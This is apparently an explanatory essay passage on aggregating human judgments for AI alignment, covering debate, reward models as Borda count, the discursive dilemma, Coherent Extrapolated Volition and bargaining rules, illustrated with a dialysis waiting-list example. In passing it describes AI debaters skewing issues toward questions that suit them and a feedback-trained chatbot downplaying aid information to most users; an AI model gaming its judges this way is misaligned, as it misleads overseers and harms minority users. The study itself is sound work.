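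Debaters competing for these 23 votes would not settle on any of the three winners. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so a debater who always defended the same option would lose to an opponent who knew which one it was. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe two AI systems competing directly for a population's preference. The best strategy is a random mix called a *maximal lottery*, which no other strategy beats on average. Here a debater would defend B with probability 7/11, A with probability 3/11 and C with probability 1/11. The trained system's answer would then depend partly on chance, even though every voter had a definite opinion.

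### Small gains for many, large losses for a few

A vote also leaves out how much people stand to gain or lose. Take a proposal that gives 60 people one unit of well-being each and costs 40 people five units each. If everyone votes for their own interest, the proposal wins by 60 to 40, but total well-being changes by

$$60 \times 1 - 40 \times 5 = -140.$$

If the 40 people lost only half a unit each, the total would rise by 40, but the vote would still be 60 to 40. A debater rewarded for votes would have the same incentive to defend the proposal in both cases.

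Reflective judges may not vote selfishly, though. The opposing debater could point out that the losers would lose five times as much as the winners would gain, and would need to persuade only 11 of the 60 to change sides. This is an advantage of debate over a silent poll. But the argument works only if enough of the majority care about the minority, and if the judges understand that they should decide what is best for everyone rather than for themselves.

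*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some of the others may never find out how they could afford college.

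Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the option with the highest average benefit from pooled comparisons, even an unlimited number of them. According to Halpern and colleagues, getting two comparisons from each person instead of one can help, because the pattern of answers shows which kinds of people are in the population. How long someone takes to choose may also indicate how much they care. Even then, somebody has to decide how to compare one person's loss with another's gain, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

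### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers often collect verdicts from many judges, train a *reward model* to predict them, and reward debaters with the model's scores instead of the votes themselves. The standard method gives each answer $a$ a score $r(a)$ and assumes that every judge prefers $a$ to $b$ with the same probability, $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $\sigma$ again converts a number into a probability.

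Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this method ranks answers by their Borda count. For this purpose they define it as an average:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of judges who prefer $a$ to $b$. It orders answers in the same way as the points system above.

When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted average success against the others equals its actual average success, which is its Borda count. The predicted average rises whenever the answer's score rises. So of any two answers, the one with the higher Borda count also has the higher score.

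Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats the Borda result as established. The Borda result has a strange consequence for the dialysis pool. Suppose the network collects comparisons among 35, 50 and 60, then collects them again after adding 30, which is nobody's first choice.

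| Answer | Borda points without 30 | Borda points with 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 110 | 165 |
| 50 | 100 | 155 |
| 35 | 90 | 190 |
| 30 | – | 90 |

Adding 30 changes the winner from 60 to 35, even though no judge's preferences change. All 100 judges prefer 35 to 30, which gives 35 many easy wins, while 60 still beats each rival by only 55 to 45. The same judges would therefore choose 60 if debaters competed directly for their votes, but the result would be 35 if the network first trained a reward model on comparisons among these four numbers.

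This favors the patients here, but a different extra option could have favored the contractors. Whoever chooses the answers to compare can influence the result, even by accident. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce many near copies of the same answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, although the developer must decide what counts as similar.

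Many developers also replace each set of votes with the majority's choice before they train the reward model, and this step would reverse the result again. The scores then follow the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. With 30 included, 60 wins all three of its contests and comes first.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models must generalize from limited data, and Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that some simple ones can rank an answer above one that every judge prefers. To find out which rule it is using, a network would have to test the trained model on questions where it already knows how the judges divide.

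### When majorities accept each step but reject the conclusion

Some debates split a large question into smaller claims and put each to the judges separately. Suppose three judges must decide whether the clinic should rank patients by expected years of life. The debaters agree that it should only if doctors can estimate those years reliably and more expected years give a patient a stronger claim to a place.

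| Judge | Are the estimates reliable? | Do more years give a stronger claim? | Should the clinic rank patients this way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Patient | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority verdicts are inconsistent even though each judge is consistent. The ranking goes ahead if the judges vote on the two claims, but not if they vote on the conclusion. This is the *discursive dilemma*, which Christian List and Philip Pettit analyzed in 2002.

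The problem gets worse with more claims. If a conclusion requires five claims, and a different 11 percent of judges reject each one, every claim has 89 percent support but only 45 percent of judges accept the conclusion. A debater who wants the conclusion to pass should therefore ask for separate votes on the claims, and the opponent should ask for a single vote on the conclusion. If different judges decide each claim, as would be natural in a long debate, nobody votes on the conclusion and the conflict stays hidden.

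When a conclusion rests on purely factual claims, voting on each claim separately is sometimes more accurate than a single vote on the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion requires two claims to be true, and three independent judges are each right about each claim 70 percent of the time. If both claims are true, separate votes lead to the correct conclusion 61 percent of the time and a single vote 49 percent of the time. If only one is true, separate votes are correct 83 percent of the time and a single vote 89 percent.

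The clinic's question combines a factual claim with a moral one, so the network could instead have specialists check the survival estimates, then tell all three judges the result and ask them to vote on the conclusion. If the estimates are reliable, the patient will switch to yes and the ranking will pass by two to one. If they aren't, all three will reject it.

### Reflecting alone or together

The 100 judges in the pool reflected separately before the network combined their verdicts. The network could instead let them deliberate together before they vote.

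Conversation might add something even though a fully informed contractor already knows everything the patients could report. People who talk to each other may come to care about each other, trade concessions, or look for a standard that everyone in the room can accept.

A patient, a nurse and a contractor might reach idealized numbers of 35, 45 and 60 after reflecting separately. The median is 45. If they deliberate together and the nurse and the contractor move halfway toward the patient, the median becomes 40. If the patient and the nurse move halfway toward the contractor, it becomes 52.5. All three might be satisfied with either process and have no false beliefs, so full information alone isn't enough to decide which result to prefer.

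Reflecting separately protects people from pressure to conform, which was a problem in Carro and colleagues' panels. But it may rule out compromises that people would be glad to have made. Collecting private verdicts before and after a group discussion would at least show how far each person had moved.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a very powerful AI system that would act on humanity's wishes as they would be if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. He thinks it would be a mistake to predict what people would become in isolation, because other people are part of how anyone develops morally. He also allows for excluding some social influences if people would not want them to count. Deciding which to exclude is itself a moral choice, though CEV is supposed to base it on people's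 own wishes.

### Acting only where people's wishes agree

In a remark quoted in LessWrong's *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky explains that a CEV system should act only on the parts of people's wishes that agree, and should otherwise keep acceptable options open. "Coherent" therefore doesn't mean that everyone will end up agreeing. Arbital's reference article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives an example. Nearly everyone would want an AI system to stop them from being turned into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings, so the system should prevent the paperclips without interfering in the choice of toppings.

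CEV takes into account how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people hold it. Yudkowsky writes that a strong and clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might balance a weak and confused preference of 60 percent. He also thinks it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and he is especially wary of acting on wishes that today's people could not understand. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow, that may justify protecting the cheesecake we have but not filling our lives with it.

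For the clinic, these principles could rule out favoring donors, but they would not settle the choice between 35 and 60. Both groups hold their views firmly, and the clinic can't keep both options open because somebody needs the dialysis place this week.

Critics have also asked what happens if people agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky concedes that if 80 percent of humanity turned out to be selfish even after reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. When a reader objected that some rights should not depend on a vote, he replied that an AI system could learn about such rights only from people, and that programmers who wrote their own list of rights into the system would be imposing their morality on everyone else. At most, he would let someone look at the predicted outcome and switch the system off.

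Arbital suggests a more elaborate safeguard. The wishes of the project's contributors would also be extrapolated, and used to approve or reject the result for humanity but not to amend it. If that result was rejected, the system would try again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If the second result was also rejected, the system would shut down. This could prevent a disaster, but it gives the contributors a power that nobody else has. The equivalent at the hospital would be to let the network's managers reject the patients' verdict.

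Another risk is that developers adjust the method until people seem to agree. Arbital says that if extrapolated wishes failed to agree on anything, the developers would probably have chosen a silly way to extrapolate them. That is reasonable when the question is whether people want to be turned into paperclips, but it would be a poor reason to keep redefining "reflection" until contractors and patients both said 50. Yudkowsky would allow at most about three attempts, because anyone who tried many versions could pick the one they liked.

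Yudkowsky had doubts about his rules for weighing agreement. Later in the same essay, he says they may not belong in the system's starting design, because a requirement to compromise could make that design too hard to replace with a better one. His advice for ordinary people also applies well to proxy judges. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, people should treat the disagreement as final and not claim to be following the friend's deeper wishes.

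### Four rules for the dialysis ward

The network must choose a number, so it has to compare the rules for choosing one. Assume each judge is worse off the further the result is from their own number.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority rule | 60 |
| Average, with each patient counting five times | 40 |
| Bargaining, if the existing rule is 80 | 60 |
| Bargaining, if the existing rule is 10 | 35 |
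| A veto for each group, if the existing rule is 50 | 50 |

Majority rule is easy to explain and treats every judge equally. But it gives the patients no influence as long as the contractors outnumber them, even though only the patients' lives are at stake.

*Weighting by stakes* addresses this. The unweighted average would be about 49, and counting each patient five times lowers it to 40. But someone has to choose the weights, and the result could be anything between 35 and 49 depending on how much more the patients count. Weighting also helps less when the disagreement is between patients on the waiting list. An 80-year-old and a 30-year-old who both need the last place each have a great deal at stake, and they may want opposite rules.

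Averages of any kind also reward exaggeration. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three evaluators honestly rate an answer at 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. The first can lower the average to 4 by answering 0, but the median stays at 6. In the dialysis pool, the patients could bring the unweighted average down to 35 by all answering about 4 instead of 35. If the contractors then answered 100 and the patients answered 0, the average would be 55, a result nobody had asked for. A median would prevent this, but it would also return the network to 60.

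*Bargaining* looks for a result that both groups prefer to what happens if they fail to agree. One standard version, due to John Nash, picks the number with the largest product of the two groups' gains. If the existing rule is 80, the contractors start 20 points from their number and the patients start 45 points from theirs. For any new number $x$ between 40 and 60, the product of their gains is

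$$(x - 40)(80 - x),$$

which is largest when $x$ is 60. If the existing rule is 10, the same method gives 35. The groups' values are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from a rule that neither group chose.

A badly chosen fallback for failed negotiations can be disastrous. Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, which Arbital discusses as a way to combine people's wishes, originally assumed that one participant chosen at random would become dictator if negotiations failed. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who truly wants others to suffer. Suppose 1 percent of people would create a hell 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good. The fallback is then worth $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$ to everyone else, which is worse than nothing. The 1 percent could demand almost everything in return for not carrying out their wishes. Yudkowsky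 agrees that this is reason enough to reject that fallback.

A *veto* protects each group from changes that would make it worse off, but it also makes the existing rule hard to change. If that rule is 50, the patients will block any increase and the contractors any decrease. If it is 80, both groups would accept any number from 40 up to 80, so the veto doesn't determine which number to adopt. Vetoes are more useful for ruling out particular abuses, such as favoring donors, than for choosing a number.

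None of these rules is right for every decision, but the network can at least choose one openly. Conitzer and colleagues propose that several evaluators rank the answers to each question and that developers combine the rankings with a stated rule before training the reward model. The network's patients could then see, for example, that the rule was a median, and object that it left them out.

### From a sample to everyone affected

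Whichever rule the network chooses, it can ask only some of the people affected about some of the questions a clinic will face. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, studies when a rule based on such a sample will also suit the whole population. Each item in the sample is one person's view on one issue. For yes-or-no issues, it is enough to have a sample of size

$$|S| \geq \frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\, V \left(\log V + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

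Here $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable gap between how often a policy agrees with the sample and how often it agrees with the population, $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of a larger gap, and $c$ is a constant. $V$ measures how flexible the available policies are. Halving $\epsilon$ requires slightly more than four times as many answers.

A flexible policy needs more answers from judges because it can fit chance features of the sample. A clinic needs few answers to set a single cutoff for all patients. A language model that can treat every situation differently needs far more, or it may satisfy the sampled judges on the issues they happened to discuss and do badly on everything else. Qiu compares this to election candidates who tailor their messages to a few prominent issues, so that voters have to watch more debates to learn what the candidates are like.

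The formula assumes that the network draws both people and issues at random, with important issues more likely to come up. A hired pool is not a random sample of people, and debaters may skew the choice of issues if they can steer the discussion toward questions that suit them.

Qiu shows that majority voting with a large enough sample comes close to the policy that agrees with the population as often as possible. That is reassuring only if agreement is the right goal. Approving the proposal that slightly helps 60 people and badly hurts 40 would score 60 percent, while rejecting it would score 40 percent. Qiu also proves versions of Arrow's theorem for issues with three or more options, so the network would still have to choose between rules even with a bigger sample.

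### Reporting the split, or waiting

When the judges remain divided, a developer could train the AI system to say so. Conitzer and colleagues suggest presenting a short list of answers that together reflect what people think. If someone asks the system how much expected years of life should count, it could explain the case for 60 and the case for 35, and say how many judges supported each.

To do this, the developer needs a reward model that preserves disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues built one that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which some people had judged how helpful a chatbot's answers were and others how harmless, without labeling which judgments were which. In one version of the model, the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness judgments, 77 percent when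 it learned only from the harmlessness judgments, and 53 percent when it learned from both. The drop showed that people were judging by different standards, but not which standard was better.

Reporting how the judges split still leaves someone to decide who gets the dialysis place. If the network's director reads that the split is 55 to 45 and picks 60, the majority's choice, the director has applied majority rule. Reporting the split is better than hiding it, because the director then has to defend that choice to the patients.

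Conitzer and colleagues also consider building separate AI systems for groups that disagree. The network could let one clinic use 35 and another use 60. But patients with few expected years would have a reason to go to the first clinic, which would lengthen its waiting list and undo some of the benefit of its rule.

Waiting is more attractive when nothing bad happens in the meantime. If an AI system finds people's wishes too chaotic to predict, Yudkowsky wants it to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely. That makes sense for a system that might otherwise remake the world based on a guess. But at the clinic, waiting also favors some patients over others.

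How much that matters depends on the existing rule. If it is 80, contractors and patients both prefer 60, so the network can move to 60 immediately and continue the argument. It should say that this step is temporary, since otherwise the contractors will have exactly what they wanted and no reason to continue. If the existing rule is 50, every change makes one group worse off, and waiting a few months while the network gathers more evidence or consults more people is easier to defend.

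The network could also divide the places between the two rules. Arbital suggests something similar for a helper who can bring only one kind of juice to two people. If there is no kind they both like, the helper should look for one that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and flip a coin to decide who gets the juice they like. Dialysis places come up repeatedly, so the clinic could fill 45 out of every 100 by the patients' rule and 55 by the contractors', choosing at random which rule applies to each place. Neither group would lose every time, but some patients would miss out only because of the draw. The network would have to explain this to them, and they might reasonably ask why the contractors' rule applied to any of the places.
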